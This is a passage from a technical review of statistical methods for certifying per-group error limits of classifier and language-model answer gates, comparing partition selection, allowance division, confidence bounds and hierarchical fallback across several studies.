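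Priye and colleagues gave several selection rules the same eight partitions to separate the effect of choosing on fresh labels from the effect of having good candidates. They simulated 64 conditions with 12 or 40 groups and 800 or 3,200 labels, and set aside 20% of the labels for planning.

Choosing a partition on the selection half gave 0.048 more coverage than choosing on the construction half, and coverage was higher in 53 of the 64 conditions. It gave 0.032 more coverage than choosing uniformly at random from the pool of eight. Choosing on the construction half was therefore about 0.016 worse on average than choosing at random, as one would expect if a partition looks better than it is on the labels used to build it.

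The availability formula contributed less. A cruder rule adds up the traffic of all units whose estimated error is within the limit, regardless of their chance of passing. The full rule beat this one by 0.016 on average, though the median difference was 0.0002.

Adding the three structured candidates (direct optimisation, support-balanced and equal-count) to the five random-order partitions made little difference. Mean coverage rose by 0.003, the median change was zero, and the larger pool did better in 29 conditions and worse in 31. In another set of simulations, mean coverage rose by about 0.010, and the median change was again zero.

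Choosing among five random-order partitions instead of using just one raised mean coverage from 0.258 to 0.274, but with 100 candidates it was still 0.274. This is not surprising, because a selection set of limited size can't distinguish among many similar partitions.

All three structured candidates rely on the order from lowest to highest estimated error, which performed worse than a random order. Priye and colleagues compared support-balanced partitions built on that order with partitions built on 20 random orders. The estimated order beat the median random order 33% of the time and the best random order 9% of the time. Mean coverage was 0.249 with the estimated order and 0.282 with a random order.

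Noise in the estimates is one possible reason, but sorting can reduce coverage even when the estimates are perfect. Suppose that four equally common groups have error rates of 2%, 2%, 12% and 12%, that the limit is 10%, and that raising the threshold doesn't help:

| Units | Error rates of the two units | Traffic served with ample data |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted: 2% with 2%, 12% with 12% | 2% and 12% | 50% |
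| Mixed: 2% with 12%, twice | 7% and 7% | 100% |

Two of the three ways to pair these groups are mixed, so a random order would usually serve more traffic. But the extra traffic comes from the two groups that exceed the limit, and averaging hides their high error rates. An operator who judges partitions only by certified coverage would count this as an improvement. The example doesn't establish how much of the advantage of random orders in the simulations came from such averaging, but it gives an operator a reason to check the estimated error rates inside each merged unit before accepting a random grouping.

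Each half of the planning data is used either to build candidate partitions or to choose among them, so Priye and colleagues also tried using more of the data for selection. They scored the same candidates on all the planning labels, and also with five-fold cross-fitting, which rotates data between roles so that every label contributes. Neither method beat the single held-out half. The median change was zero and the mean was slightly negative, which they attribute to scoring candidates on labels that had also been used to build them. The candidates stayed fixed throughout, so the result is little evidence about a more computationally demanding version that builds new candidates for every fold.

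### Thirty trained intent classifiers

Simulated error rates may not resemble those of real classifiers, so Priye and colleagues trained 30 of them: five DeBERTa and five DistilRoBERTa models on each of HWU64, BANKING77 (77 kinds of question to a bank) and CLINC150 (150 kinds of request to an assistant). They divided each model's evaluation data 30 times, with 10% for construction, 10% for selection, 60% for certification and 20% for measuring coverage. Averaging the published effects for each set of five models gives these gains over support balancing, in percentage points of traffic:

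| Dataset | Model | J = 13 | J = 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | DeBERTa | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| BANKING77 | DistilRoBERTa | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| CLINC150 | DeBERTa | 21.3 | 15.7 |
| CLINC150 | DistilRoBERTa | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| HWU64 | DeBERTa | 17.6 | 16.5 |
| HWU64 | DistilRoBERTa | 11.8 | 8.6 |

Counting each model once at each J gives 60 effects, ranging from −0.002 to 0.272, of which 59 were positive. The negative one came from DistilRoBERTa on BANKING77, where the models classified only 65% to 69% of in-scope test requests correctly and the precision target was 0.90.

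The direction is very consistent, but the 60 confirmations are not independent, because the two values of J share the same models and all the models come from three datasets. With five models in a cell, even a unanimous result has a two-sided sign-test p-value of 0.0625, so Priye and colleagues do not claim statistical significance.

The comparison with random orders is also mixed. At J = 13, the held-out method with DeBERTa served more traffic than the average random-order partition on BANKING77 and HWU64, but less on CLINC150. Its largest gain over support balancing was also on CLINC150, so that gain reflects how poorly support balancing performed there at least as much as how well the selection step did. With DistilRoBERTa, the differences from random orders were small and varied in direction. Direct optimisation also kept more coverage in several of the BANKING77 and HWU64 settings.

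No type of partition was always best for these classifiers. Random-order partitions made up 49% of the 16,200 selections, the support-balanced partition 28%, direct optimisation 17% and equal-count 5%. Five of the eight candidates were random-order partitions, so a uniform draw would have selected that type more often, 62.5% of the time. Part of the support-balanced partition's share came from a rule that breaks ties in its favour.

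### Where simpler planners did better

The comparisons above let the planner merge any intents. When Priye and colleagues confined units to HWU64's 18 named scenarios, direct optimisation beat the held-out method for all ten models at both values of J, which makes 20 wins out of 20. Mean coverage was:

| Model | Units J | Direct optimisation | Held-out choice among all eight | Held-out choice among random orders |
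|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 21 | 0.392 | 0.341 | 0.336 |
| DeBERTa | 34 | 0.352 | 0.320 | 0.184 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 21 | 0.284 | 0.255 | 0.224 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 34 | 0.260 | 0.233 | 0.097 |

The directly optimised partition was one of the eight candidates, so the selection step lost coverage when it chose a worse one. Random orders could only rearrange the intents within a scenario, whereas direct optimisation could also change how many units each scenario got. At J = 34, random orders served little more than half as much traffic as direct optimisation with DeBERTa, and well under half with DistilRoBERTa. The simulation result suggesting that structured candidates were almost worthless evidently doesn't carry over to a problem with fixed boundaries.

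Results on the four other gates were less consistent. All methods chose from the same candidates, and the figures are averages over ten divisions of each dataset:

| Gate | Best single planner | Held-out choice among all eight | Held-out choice among random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 0.916 (direct) | 0.901 | 0.925 |
| Comment moderation | 0.875 (support-balanced) | 0.716 | 0.879 |
| Skin lesions | 0.760 (direct) | 0.873 | 0.736 |
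| Film recommendation | 0.448 (direct) | 0.336 | 0.308 |

"Best single planner" here means the better of direct optimisation and support balancing. The full method beat both by 11 points or more on skin lesions, but on tool calls and moderation it did worse than choosing among random orders alone. The margin on tool calls was only about two points. Four tool categories can be divided into three units in only six ways, so the eight candidates must have included duplicates, and any method had few distinct partitions to choose from.

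The moderation result is harder to explain because the full method lost to support balancing by 16 points, but beat it by 17.6 points in a separate comparison over six divisions of the same dataset. Priye and colleagues conclude that the method's apparent advantage depends on both the comparator and the selection protocol. Because there was only one trained model per gate, an operator can't use either figure to predict results on a different moderation system.

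### Learning groups with and without separate data

Some systems have no declared groups and have to learn them from data. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that answers a prompt with a fast model when that model's uncertainty is low, and otherwise with a slower model that reasons at length. The paper counts an error when the system's answer is wrong and the slow model's would have been right. Its guarantee limits the share of such errors among all prompts in a group, including those that go to the slow model, so it resembles a guarantee on joint error and does not limit selective error.

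Their method for unknown groups, C-PAC, clusters prompts by uncertainty and sets a separate threshold for each cluster. If it learns the clusters on one part of the data and the thresholds on another, every learned group stays within the error limit ε with the stated confidence. This remains true even if the clustering is poor, for the same reason that a poor partition can't invalidate a gate's certificates. If C-PAC uses the same data for both steps, the guarantee weakens to

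group error ≤ ε + c × (partition gap)

The partition gap is the share of prompts that the learned clustering puts in a different group from the ideal one. For roughly balanced groups, the proof gives c = 2Bk, where k is the number of groups and B is the largest possible loss. With three groups and answers that are simply right or wrong, c is 6. If the clustering misplaces 5% of prompts, a 5% limit becomes

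5% + 6 × 5% = 35%

An operator who doesn't know the ideal grouping can't calculate the gap. The proof also assumes that the confidence bound remains valid when the operator uses the same data to choose the groups, but this reuse may invalidate the bound.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with and without reuse on three reasoning benchmarks, and every group's average error stayed within its limit. Each average covers 100 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit. With Qwen models, reuse saved an additional 1.5 to 7.7 percentage points of generated tokens on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. It made almost no difference on ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, and its effect on GPQA's science questions ranged from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 5.4.

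C-PAC clusters prompts only by the model's uncertainty, so a cluster can't form just because its answers happened to be correct, as a unit can in Priye and colleagues' planner. Using the same data to learn groups and certify them may therefore be less risky when the groups are learned from confidence scores alone than when they are learned from error rates, but only separate data gives an unqualified guarantee.

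Even with separate data, C-PAC's guarantee covers each group on its own and is not a familywise promise.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* compares using separate data with reusing the same data across its hierarchy of groups. With L levels, separate data leaves each level about 1/L of the calibration examples. Reuse adds slack to the guarantee, which was below 0.01 on average but reached about 0.34 in the worst case, on a small set of science questions. Slack that large leaves the formal guarantee without much use.

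### When the split is worth its labels

The labels in the selection set could be used for certification instead. In the earlier example of four units with 2,000 certification examples, adding another 333 labels (the size of the selection set under the 10/10/60/20 division) to the certification data would raise expected certified coverage from 93.4% to 94.8%. In the simulations, the held-out method gained about two points on average over a random-order partition, with a median gain of zero, so the choice between the two uses is close in an easy case like this one.

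The split is more worthwhile when there are many groups with few labels each, the operator can merge them freely, and the score ranks outputs well. In the simulations with 500 groups, the held-out method gained 0.081 over support balancing. Direct optimisation lost 0.066 with that many groups, though in the other pool of settings. If the score is weak, the selection labels are probably better used to improve the score or the classifier. If fixed boundaries rule out most merges, the HWU64 results favour direct optimisation within those boundaries.

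For an operator who does split the planning data, five random-order partitions are a sensible starting point, and adding the structured partitions takes only more computation. Whether a gate's output is right does not depend on which unit it belongs to, so one labelled example can score every candidate partition. Thind and colleagues could not reuse checks in this way, because each safety margin led the optimiser to a different design that needed its own check. For one target cost, they used 1,500 checks to choose among five margins and 300 to certify the chosen one.

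There is no established rule for how to divide the labels. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020), on a similar problem in statistical testing, reports that its authors knew of no principled way to set the proportion, although the proportion affects how often a test succeeds. Priye and colleagues used equal halves for construction and selection, and Ding and colleagues treat the share for clustering as a tunable setting. An operator can try several proportions on simulated data with plausible error rates, provided they choose one before anyone looks at the certification labels. If regulation or differences in harm already determine every reporting unit, there is no partition to choose, and the selection labels should go to certification.

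## Dividing the error allowance and using tighter bounds

After choosing a partition, the usual procedure tests each of its J units at the failure level δ/J, but the union bound doesn't require equal shares. If unit j has its own allowance γⱼ, its chance of a false certificate is at most γⱼ, and therefore

P(at least one false certificate) ≤ γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_J

The familywise guarantee holds for any division of the error allowance that sums to at most δ, provided the operator fixes the division before seeing the certification labels. An operator who chose the division afterwards could give more to a unit that had failed, and the sum would no longer limit the chance of a false certificate.

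### Moving allowance between four units

The four units that share 2,000 certification examples had an allowance of 0.0125 each. Here is one unequal division of the same 0.05, with a true error rate of 5% in every unit as before:

| Share of traffic | Errors allowed, equal split | Availability | New allowance | Errors allowed | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78 | over 0.999 | 0.0020 | 73 | over 0.999 |
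| 30% | 43 | 0.992 | 0.0070 | 42 | 0.987 |
| 15% | 18 | 0.825 | 0.0172 | 19 | 0.881 |
| 5% | 3 | 0.258 | 0.0238 | 4 | 0.436 |

Expected certified coverage rises from 93.4% to 95.0%, and the chance that all four units pass rises from 21% to 38%. The two large units lose almost nothing because they had far more evidence than they needed.

Part of the gain comes from allowance that the equal split leaves unused because error counts are whole numbers. If the smallest unit's true error rate were 10%, it would have a 0.8% chance of passing with at most three errors in 100 examples, which is below its allowance of 1.25%. Across all four units, the equal split uses only about 0.037 of the 0.05 allowance.

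Reallocating the allowance can't make up for a serious shortage of examples. To pass with five errors, the smallest unit would need an allowance of 0.058, more than the total of 0.05, so its availability can't exceed 0.436 under any division. Merging it with the 15% unit raised expected coverage to 99% but left it without a separate certificate.

The table also assumes that the smallest unit serves exactly 100 certification examples. With 99, an allowance of 0.0238 permits only three errors, the same number as the equal split. If each unit has only one threshold to test, the operator can avoid this by counting the served examples and then setting the allowances, before looking at any labels. Given the count, the number of errors still follows a binomial distribution, so the guarantee holds.

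### How much reallocation gained in simulations

Priye and colleagues searched for the best division of δ by cutting it into small slices and adding units one at a time. For each number of slices used, the program records the highest expected coverage so far, much as their partition planner does for groups. They ran it on 7,200 simulated sets of three, five or eight units, with 800 or 3,200 certification examples and a familywise allowance of 0.10.

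When the program knew the true error rates and traffic shares, it gained 0.038 in coverage over the equal split on average, with a median of 0.028. The gain was larger with more units and a stricter target:

| Precision target | Mean gain, 3 units | Mean gain, 5 units | Mean gain, 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.043 |
| 0.90 | 0.026 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

An operator has to estimate the rates from planning data. In a second simulation with 2,880 sets of units, Priye and colleagues tried three ways of doing so:

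- Using the estimated error rate as if it were the true one gained 0.011 on average and improved coverage in 68% of cases.
- Averaging over the error rates that the planning data make plausible gained 0.014, with an improvement in 74% of cases.
- Planning for an error rate near the top of the plausible range gained only 0.005.

Averaging over the plausible error rates matters because a small planning sample can make a unit look safer than the evidence justifies. Suppose that the 15% unit has 40 planning labels with one error. Its estimated error rate is 1.5/41, or 3.7%. If that were the true rate, the unit would pass 98% of the time under the equal split, but averaged over the plausible rates, its chance of passing is 82%. Extra allowance could therefore help this unit, though a planner relying on the 98% figure would consider it wasted. Planning with pessimistic error rates does worse than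 averaging, presumably because it makes units with a decent chance of passing look hopeless and moves allowance away from them.

With estimated rates, reallocation slightly reduced coverage in easy settings, where the equal split was already close to the best. In the hardest setting (eight units, a 0.90 target, few labels and very uneven traffic), it raised coverage by 0.075 on average. Priye and colleagues consider reallocation more promising than searching for better partitions, since structured candidates had added only 0.003. But the two gains come from different simulated problems, and the team did not test reallocation on any trained model.

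To check the guarantee, they added unsafe units to 3,800 simulated sets. The chance of at least one false certificate averaged 0.0002 and never exceeded 0.02, below the permitted 0.10.

### A larger allowance is also weaker protection

The program gives more of the allowance to units where a small increase certifies much more traffic. In the example, raising the 15% unit's error limit from 18 to 19 uses 0.0047 of the allowance and adds about 0.8 points of expected coverage. Raising the smallest unit's limit from three to four adds about 0.9 points but uses 0.0113. A unit with very little traffic, or with almost no chance of passing, may get practically none of the allowance.

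The program doesn't account for how much harm an error would cause. An operator could weight each unit by importance instead of traffic, or set aside a minimum allowance for some units before dividing the rest. But giving a dangerous unit a larger allowance makes a false certificate easier to get, as well as a true one. If the smallest unit in the example were unsafe, its chance of passing could be up to 2.4% instead of 1.25%. For a tool that sends payments, it may be better to keep the allowance small and collect more labels.

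### Testing many thresholds without dividing the allowance

Each unit's allowance also has to cover the search for a threshold. Priye and colleagues use a grid of 51 thresholds. If the 15% unit divided its 0.0125 equally among them, each test would have a failure level of about 0.00025. The unit could then have at most 13 errors at its planned threshold instead of 18, and its availability there would fall from 0.825 to about 0.36.

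Fixed-sequence testing, which Priye and colleagues take from *Learn then Test*, avoids this division. Because the search stops at the first failure, a false certificate can occur only if the first unsafe threshold in the sequence passes, so every test can use the unit's full allowance. This holds even if selective error doesn't fall steadily as the threshold rises. The operator can choose any order if it is fixed in advance, but a bad order can greatly reduce coverage because one failure ends the search.

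A natural order is from most to least cautious. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) starts with small sets of recommendations and enlarges them until a test fails. Basu starts with the strictest threshold. This is sensible for joint error, because a gate that serves almost nothing makes almost no errors, and those errors are divided by the size of the whole calibration set. The strictest threshold is a poor starting point for selective error because it may serve too few examples to pass. A unit with an allowance of 0.0125 and a 10% limit needs at least 42 certification examples. If the strictest threshold serves only 20, the first test fails and the gate abstains on the whole unit. Priye and colleagues therefore start at the planned threshold and move down. *Learn then Test* also includes a version with several starting points, which divides the allowance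 among those points rather than among all the thresholds.

On MASSIVE, with 100 thresholds and a 10% limit on joint error, Basu obtained 73.8% guaranteed coverage by dividing the failure level among the thresholds and 94.0% by using fixed-sequence testing. Both results use Hoeffding's inequality, so the whole gain comes from how the failure level is allocated. Fixed-sequence testing reduced the margin added to the observed error rate from 7.9 percentage points to 4.6.

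### Hoeffding's inequality is expensive for right-or-wrong outcomes

Hoeffding's inequality adds the same margin whether the observed error rate is 3% or 50%. In the four-unit example with equal allowances, the margin is √(ln 80/(2n)), where 80 is 1/0.0125:

| Served examples | Errors allowed, Clopper–Pearson | Errors allowed, Hoeffding | Availability with Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78 | 53 | 0.70 |
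| 600 | 43 | 23 | 0.11 |
| 300 | 18 | 4 | under 0.001 |
| 100 | 3 | cannot pass | 0 |

Expected certified coverage would be about 38% instead of 93%. The choice of bound matters far more here than how the allowance is divided. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) also prefers Clopper–Pearson for yes-or-no outcomes, and found it much tighter than Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds at low and high score thresholds.

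No valid upper bound that rises with the number of errors can be lower than the Clopper–Pearson bound. Suppose another such bound were lower after E errors, and the true error rate lay between the two. By the definition of the Clopper–Pearson bound, the chance of seeing E errors or fewer would then exceed γ. In all of those cases the other bound would be below the true rate, because it rises with the number of errors, so it would fail more often than γ allows.

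### Bounds based on betting

A newer family of bounds treats evidence as winnings in a game. To show that a unit's error rate is below 10%, the operator starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that each served output will be correct. For a unit expected to have 5% errors, a good bet multiplies the wealth by 0.95/0.90 ≈ 1.056 after a correct output and by 0.05/0.10 = 0.5 after an error. If the true error rate were 10%, the average multiplier would be

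0.90 × 1.056 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 1

so the operator couldn't expect to gain. At a higher error rate the operator would expect to lose. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/γ is then at most γ, and a unit with an allowance of 0.0125 passes when its wealth reaches 80.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, develop bounds of this kind using bets that adapt to the outcomes so far. They claim an improvement over Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds, which apply to any outcome between 0 and 1. Basu cites them for a different claim, that their bound is provably tighter than Clopper–Pearson. Voráček and Orabona (2025), in *STaR-Bets*, call Clopper–Pearson the best deterministic interval for binomial data. On samples of 30 and 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes, they found the Waudby-Smith and Ramdas interval significantly worse than their own newer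 betting method, which came close to the best binomial intervals.

Basu's own results on MASSIVE don't support a general advantage for betting either. All three bounds below use fixed-sequence testing:

| Limit on joint error | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 48.5% | 6.0% |
| 2% | none | 59.1% | 62.7% |
| 5% | 51.5% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| 10% | 94.0% | 100.0% | 96.0% |

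On one dataset, the betting bound did better than Clopper–Pearson at one limit, tied at another and did worse at two. On NyayaBench v2, it tied at 5% and 10% and did better at 15% and 20%. Each dataset was split only once into calibration and test data, so small differences may be noise.

Voráček and Orabona's betting method often gives shorter intervals than Clopper–Pearson. It can do so because its result depends on the order of the outcomes as well as the number of errors. The order of independent outcomes carries no information about the error rate, so it acts like a random draw, and of two samples with the same number of errors, one may pass and the other fail. An operator using the method must fix the order of the examples in advance, because trying several orders would invalidate the bound.

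Clopper–Pearson is a sensible default for a gate whose outputs are right or wrong and whose sample size is fixed. It doesn't apply when errors have degrees, such as the share of pixels an image model labels wrongly. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, use a bound that tightens when the losses vary little. On one image-segmentation dataset, it certified an acceptance rate 22 percentage points higher than a Hoeffding bound did. On another, where they scored each output only as acceptable or not, the Hoeffding bound did better.

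### Borrowing from a related data source

Basu also tried to make up for scarce labels in one dataset by using results from another. The method, Transfer-Informed Betting, uses the error rate on MASSIVE to choose the first bets on NyayaBench v2, which has only 134 calibration examples. The weight on the borrowed rate after t examples is 50/(50 + t), so it falls to a half after 50 examples. If the source dataset is misleading, the bets are bad and coverage falls, but the guarantee still holds because the operator places every bet before seeing the outcome.

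Borrowing data raised coverage only from 5.5% to 6.9% at a 5% limit, or about two more requests in a test set of 146. It made no difference at limits of 10% and above. Coverage at the 10% limit was 18.5%, over five times the coverage from the Hoeffding bound, but the Clopper–Pearson bound gave the same result without borrowed data.

Basu claims to prove that borrowing always gives a bound at least as tight as not borrowing when the two sources match, but the proof wrongly assumes that the informed bet grows faster on every example. When two bets differ, one does better after an error and the other after a correct output, so the uninformed bet can grow more on an unlucky sample. The proof that the bound is valid also has a sign reversed, although the standard argument for betting bounds fixes this.

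A second borrowing method in the same paper is less trustworthy, and its results shouldn't count as certificates. The paper reports 3.4% coverage for this method at a 1% limit on joint error, with a failure level of 0.10. Without relying on the other dataset, establishing that limit would take 230 examples even if none were errors, and there were only 134. The printed formula also has a free tuning parameter λ. If there are no observed errors, raising λ pushes the bound towards zero whatever the sample size.

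It is safer to use labels from another deployment only for planning. They can help choose the partition, the starting thresholds and the division of the error allowance, while the certification labels still come from the gate's own traffic.

### Adding labels where certification is close

A random sample of traffic contains few examples from a small unit, but the operator can sample each unit separately. A unit's certificate covers only its own served outputs, so labelling extra examples from that unit does not bias the test, as long as they are chosen at random from those outputs.

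Suppose that the operator in the four-unit example can afford another 100 labels:

| Where the labels go | Unit's availability before | After | Gain in expected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the 5% unit | 0.258 | 0.583 | 1.6 points |
| All to the 15% unit | 0.825 | 0.927 | 1.5 points |

The two choices certify almost the same amount of extra traffic, but the first more than doubles the small unit's chance of a certificate. If the operator sampled from all traffic instead, only about five of the 100 labels would come from that unit. Priye and colleagues draw their certification data from the whole pool, so their results don't measure how much targeted labelling would help in practice.

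The operator has to decide on the extra labels before testing. If the smallest unit fails with four errors and the operator then labels 100 more examples and retests it at the same level, an unsafe unit gets a second chance to pass. If the operator plans two tests in advance, each can use half of the unit's allowance. The smallest unit then passes with up to two errors in its first 100 examples or up to nine in the full 200, whereas a single test on all 200 would allow up to ten.

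With betting, the operator doesn't have to plan the number of tests. Betting limits the chance that wealth ever reaches 1/γ, so the operator can check after every label and stop at any time. With the bets above and a true error rate of 5%, a unit would need about 265 served examples on average to reach a wealth of 80. A fixed sample of 300 fails about one time in six, but with betting the operator can keep testing an unlucky unit. The operator can also use each new label on whichever unit is closest to passing, because each unit's limit holds regardless of how the operator chooses the next unit to sample.

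This flexibility reduces the chance of passing at any particular sample size. An operator who checked the wealth only after 300 examples could accept at most 15 errors, compared with 18 under Clopper–Pearson. With the fixed bets above, wealth also tends to shrink in the long run when a unit's true error rate is between about 7.2% and 10%, even though that is within the limit. Adaptive bets like those of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas reduce this problem, but a unit with 9% errors would still need thousands of labels to pass.

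## What to do with a subgroup that cannot be certified

Some units will fail their tests, and the operator may have no money for more labels. A unit that fails may still be safe. The smallest unit in the four-unit example has 100 served certification examples, a 10% limit and an allowance of 0.0125, so it passes with up to three errors. To show with the same confidence that its error rate is above 10%, the operator would need to see at least 18 errors. Any count from four to 17 is too high to certify the unit and too low to show that it exceeds the limit.

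The operator then has four options:

| Response | What users in the group receive | What the operator can still claim |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain for the group | No automatic answer, so usually a person decides | Every answer served comes from a certified unit |
| Answer under a broader group's certificate | Answers that meet the broader group's threshold | Average error is within the limit across everything served at that threshold |
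| Answer with a descriptive estimate | Answers, along with an observed error count | What happened in the sample, with no limit on the true error rate |
| Withhold the subgroup claim and keep the global one | The same service as everyone else | Average error is within the limit across the whole gate |

An operator who may want a broader certificate has to include it among the planned tests. In the example, adding a test of the whole gate brings the number of tests to five and lowers the significance level of each from 0.0125 to 0.01. The smallest unit can still pass with three errors. If the operator instead waits for a unit to fail, merges it with one that passed, and retests the pair on the same labels, the extra test increases the chance of a false certificate.

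### Abstaining for the whole group

Priye and colleagues' gate abstains automatically when a unit fails. Abstaining works best when the group is small and there is a safe alternative to an automatic answer. Syed and Yasaei argue that it would have little downside to keep sounding every alarm from recordings without a usable pulse signal. In that group, 16 of 213 suppressed alarms were genuine, so the policy would bring back those 16 along with 197 false alarms. The 213 were only about 3% of all suppressed alarms. Certifying the group separately would mean more tests on very little data. They call refusing to suppress these alarms a policy decision, not a statistical one.

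Excluding a group after the whole gate has passed changes the global claim slightly. If the certified limit is α and the excluded group supplied a share w of served traffic, the error rate among the remaining outputs is at most

α / (1 − w)

For the alarms, that is 5%/0.97, or about 5.2%. If the excluded group had supplied half of the served traffic, the limit would be 5%/0.5, or 10%.

If many groups fail certification, abstaining on all of them leaves many requests unanswered. On MASSIVE, Basu's gate answered 94.0% of requests under one aggregate guarantee, but when each intent was tested separately, only calendar passed. Calendar requests made up about 30% of the calibration data, and the gate could serve 60.7% of them. A gate that answered only certified intents would therefore have served about 18% of all requests.

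How many cases are sent for human review also depends on the cost assigned to a review. In one experiment, Li and Yu let a chest X-ray policy refer cases to a human, and assumed that a referral was never harmful. On a scale where taking no action for a COVID-19 patient costs 10, the policy referred every case when a referral cost 0.3 and 22% of cases when it cost 0.7. The model leaves out staff limits and harm from waiting.

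An operator can make a similar comparison for one uncertified group. If reviewers are always right, answering automatically is cheaper than a review when

error rate × cost of a wrong answer < cost of a review

Suppose five of 100 sampled answers were wrong, so the upper bound on the error rate is about 11.3% at a failure level of 0.025. If a wrong answer is as bad as having to do five reviews, answering is better even at an 11.3% error rate, but if it is as bad as 50 reviews, abstaining is better even at the observed 5%.

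Abstention can leave the same people waiting for a human every time. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* therefore recommends monitoring both how often each group gets an answer and how often those answers are wrong.

### Falling back through a hierarchy

The method in that paper, HG-CRC, gives users in an uncertified group another chance of an answer. Its groups form a tree. The most specific groups are the leaves, broader groups are their parents, and the root contains everything. Each group in the tree, or node, gets its own threshold and an equal share of the error allowance. Calibration works upwards:

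1. For each leaf with at least 30 calibration examples, compute the Clopper–Pearson bound at 100 thresholds and keep the most permissive threshold that meets the limit.
2. Remove the calibration examples that the leaf would answer.
3. Calibrate the parent on the examples that remain, and continue up to the root.

In use, the gate tries the leaf first and then each broader group, and abstains if no certified node accepts the answer.

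The second step matters because the leaves tend to answer the easier questions. Suppose a parent group has 1,000 questions and the model gets 80 wrong. If the leaves answer 600 of them with 12 errors, the other 400 contain 68 errors, a rate of 17%. A test on all 1,000 would give an error rate of 8%, but the parent will only answer questions like the other 400.

The minimum of 30 examples is too low for the settings in the main experiment. Splitting an allowance of 0.05 among five nodes gives each test a failure level of 0.01. At that level, a node needs at least 44 examples to pass a 10% limit, even if the classifier makes no errors on them. A node with 30 to 43 examples would take a share of the allowance but could never pass.

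The default, in-sample variant of HG-CRC reuses the same calibration examples at every level, so its guarantee is weaker than that of the split variant, which gives each level separate data. In 200 repeated divisions of a science benchmark, splitting lowered coverage by 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Neither variant was detectably safer, although 200 divisions of one small dataset could fail to reveal a modest difference.

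### Coverage on ARC Challenge

The main experiment used ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions, randomly split 500 times into one half for calibration and one half for testing. The error limit was 10%, and the HG-CRC results come from the in-sample variant.

| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Coverage, global gate | Coverage, HG-CRC | Observed error, global gate | Observed error, HG-CRC |
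|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.4% | 0.849 | 0.478 | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.4% | 0.695 | 0.475 | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 77.7% | 0.294 | 0.084 | 5.4% | 2.5% |

HG-CRC answered far fewer questions with all three models. Correcting for five tests explains only part of the drop. Qwen's coverage would have been 0.584 without the correction, which therefore accounts for about 11 of the 37 points lost. The rest came from using separate groups and calibrating each parent on the harder questions left over.

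The observed error rates of about 2% are far below the 10% limit. HG-CRC's overall error never exceeded the limit in 500 trials with Qwen or Llama, and exceeded it in 3.0% of trials with Gemma. According to the paper, zero violations in 500 trials is compatible with a true violation rate of about 0.6%, but that calculation assumes independent trials, and all 500 reuse the same questions.

### Why the experiment says little about subgroups

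The experiment also included a simpler method with a separate threshold for each subject and no hierarchy. Its results were identical to the global gate's for every model because the copy of ARC had no subject labels. The whole dataset counted as one subject, so both methods did the same calculation. The paper's explanation is that the global threshold already suits every group, but with only one group the results would match on any dataset.

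The HG-CRC experiment used the model's own confidence score to divide questions into easy, medium and hard groups. The easy group was roughly the third of questions with the highest confidence, and the hard group was roughly the third with the lowest. Each group was therefore a range of the ranking that the gate already used.

HG-CRC loses coverage partly because it requires each slice to meet the error limit separately. A global gate can serve some questions from an error-prone slice because the confident slice's few errors bring down the average error rate. HG-CRC cannot average across slices, so it stops earlier in the ranking.

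It also makes the most important comparison uninformative. When the researchers set a single global threshold to answer as many questions as HG-CRC, it protected the three groups about as well as HG-CRC did. With the ordinary mix of questions, the worst group's error exceeded the limit in 1.0% of trials under both methods for Qwen, 2.4% under both for Gemma, and 2.0% with the single threshold versus 2.2% with HG-CRC for Llama. The paper concludes that most of HG-CRC's apparent safety advantage came from answering fewer questions. But if a gate answers the whole easy slice, part of the medium slice and none of the hard one, it is in effect using a single threshold. Near-identical results were therefore likely whether or not hierarchies help with groups such as school subjects or patient populations.

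The ARC experiment also did not test the situation the fallback is meant for, because none of the three groups was rare. The harder benchmark MMLU-Pro has 57 subjects, but two of the three models got more than 56% of its questions wrong, and under every certified method they answered almost none. Coverage for the third model, Llama, fell from 9.1% with the global gate to about 2.7% with the hierarchy.

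### The baseline that exceeded its limit

With an allowance of 0.05, a certified gate's true error should exceed 10% in at most 5% of trials. The global gate's observed error exceeded 10% in 11.0% of trials for Qwen, 9.4% for Gemma and 9.0% for Llama. The paper attributes this to a small calibration set that makes the Clopper–Pearson bound loose. But a loose upper bound would make the gate too cautious, and the bound is valid at any sample size.

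A more likely cause is the search for a threshold. The gate tests 100 thresholds, each at the full 0.05 level, and keeps the most permissive one that passes. In Syed and Yasaei's alarm study, which used the same kind of uncorrected search, 3 of the 14 runs that passed exceeded the limit.

HG-CRC searches the same way within each node. Splitting the data between levels doesn't fix this, because each node's share of the allowance covers one test rather than a choice among 100 thresholds, and the proof for the split variant doesn't account for that choice. An operator could repair the method by dividing each node's allowance among its thresholds, or by testing the thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure.

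Even a valid gate can also show violations because test samples are finite. Suppose that one threshold, fixed in advance, answers 996 of the 1,172 questions and gets 88 wrong, an error rate of 8.8%. If each half of the data contains 498 of the answered questions, the calibration half passes with up to 38 errors. The test half then contains at least 50 errors, so its observed error rate is above 10%. A random division produces this result about 11% of the time, even though the overall error rate is within the limit.

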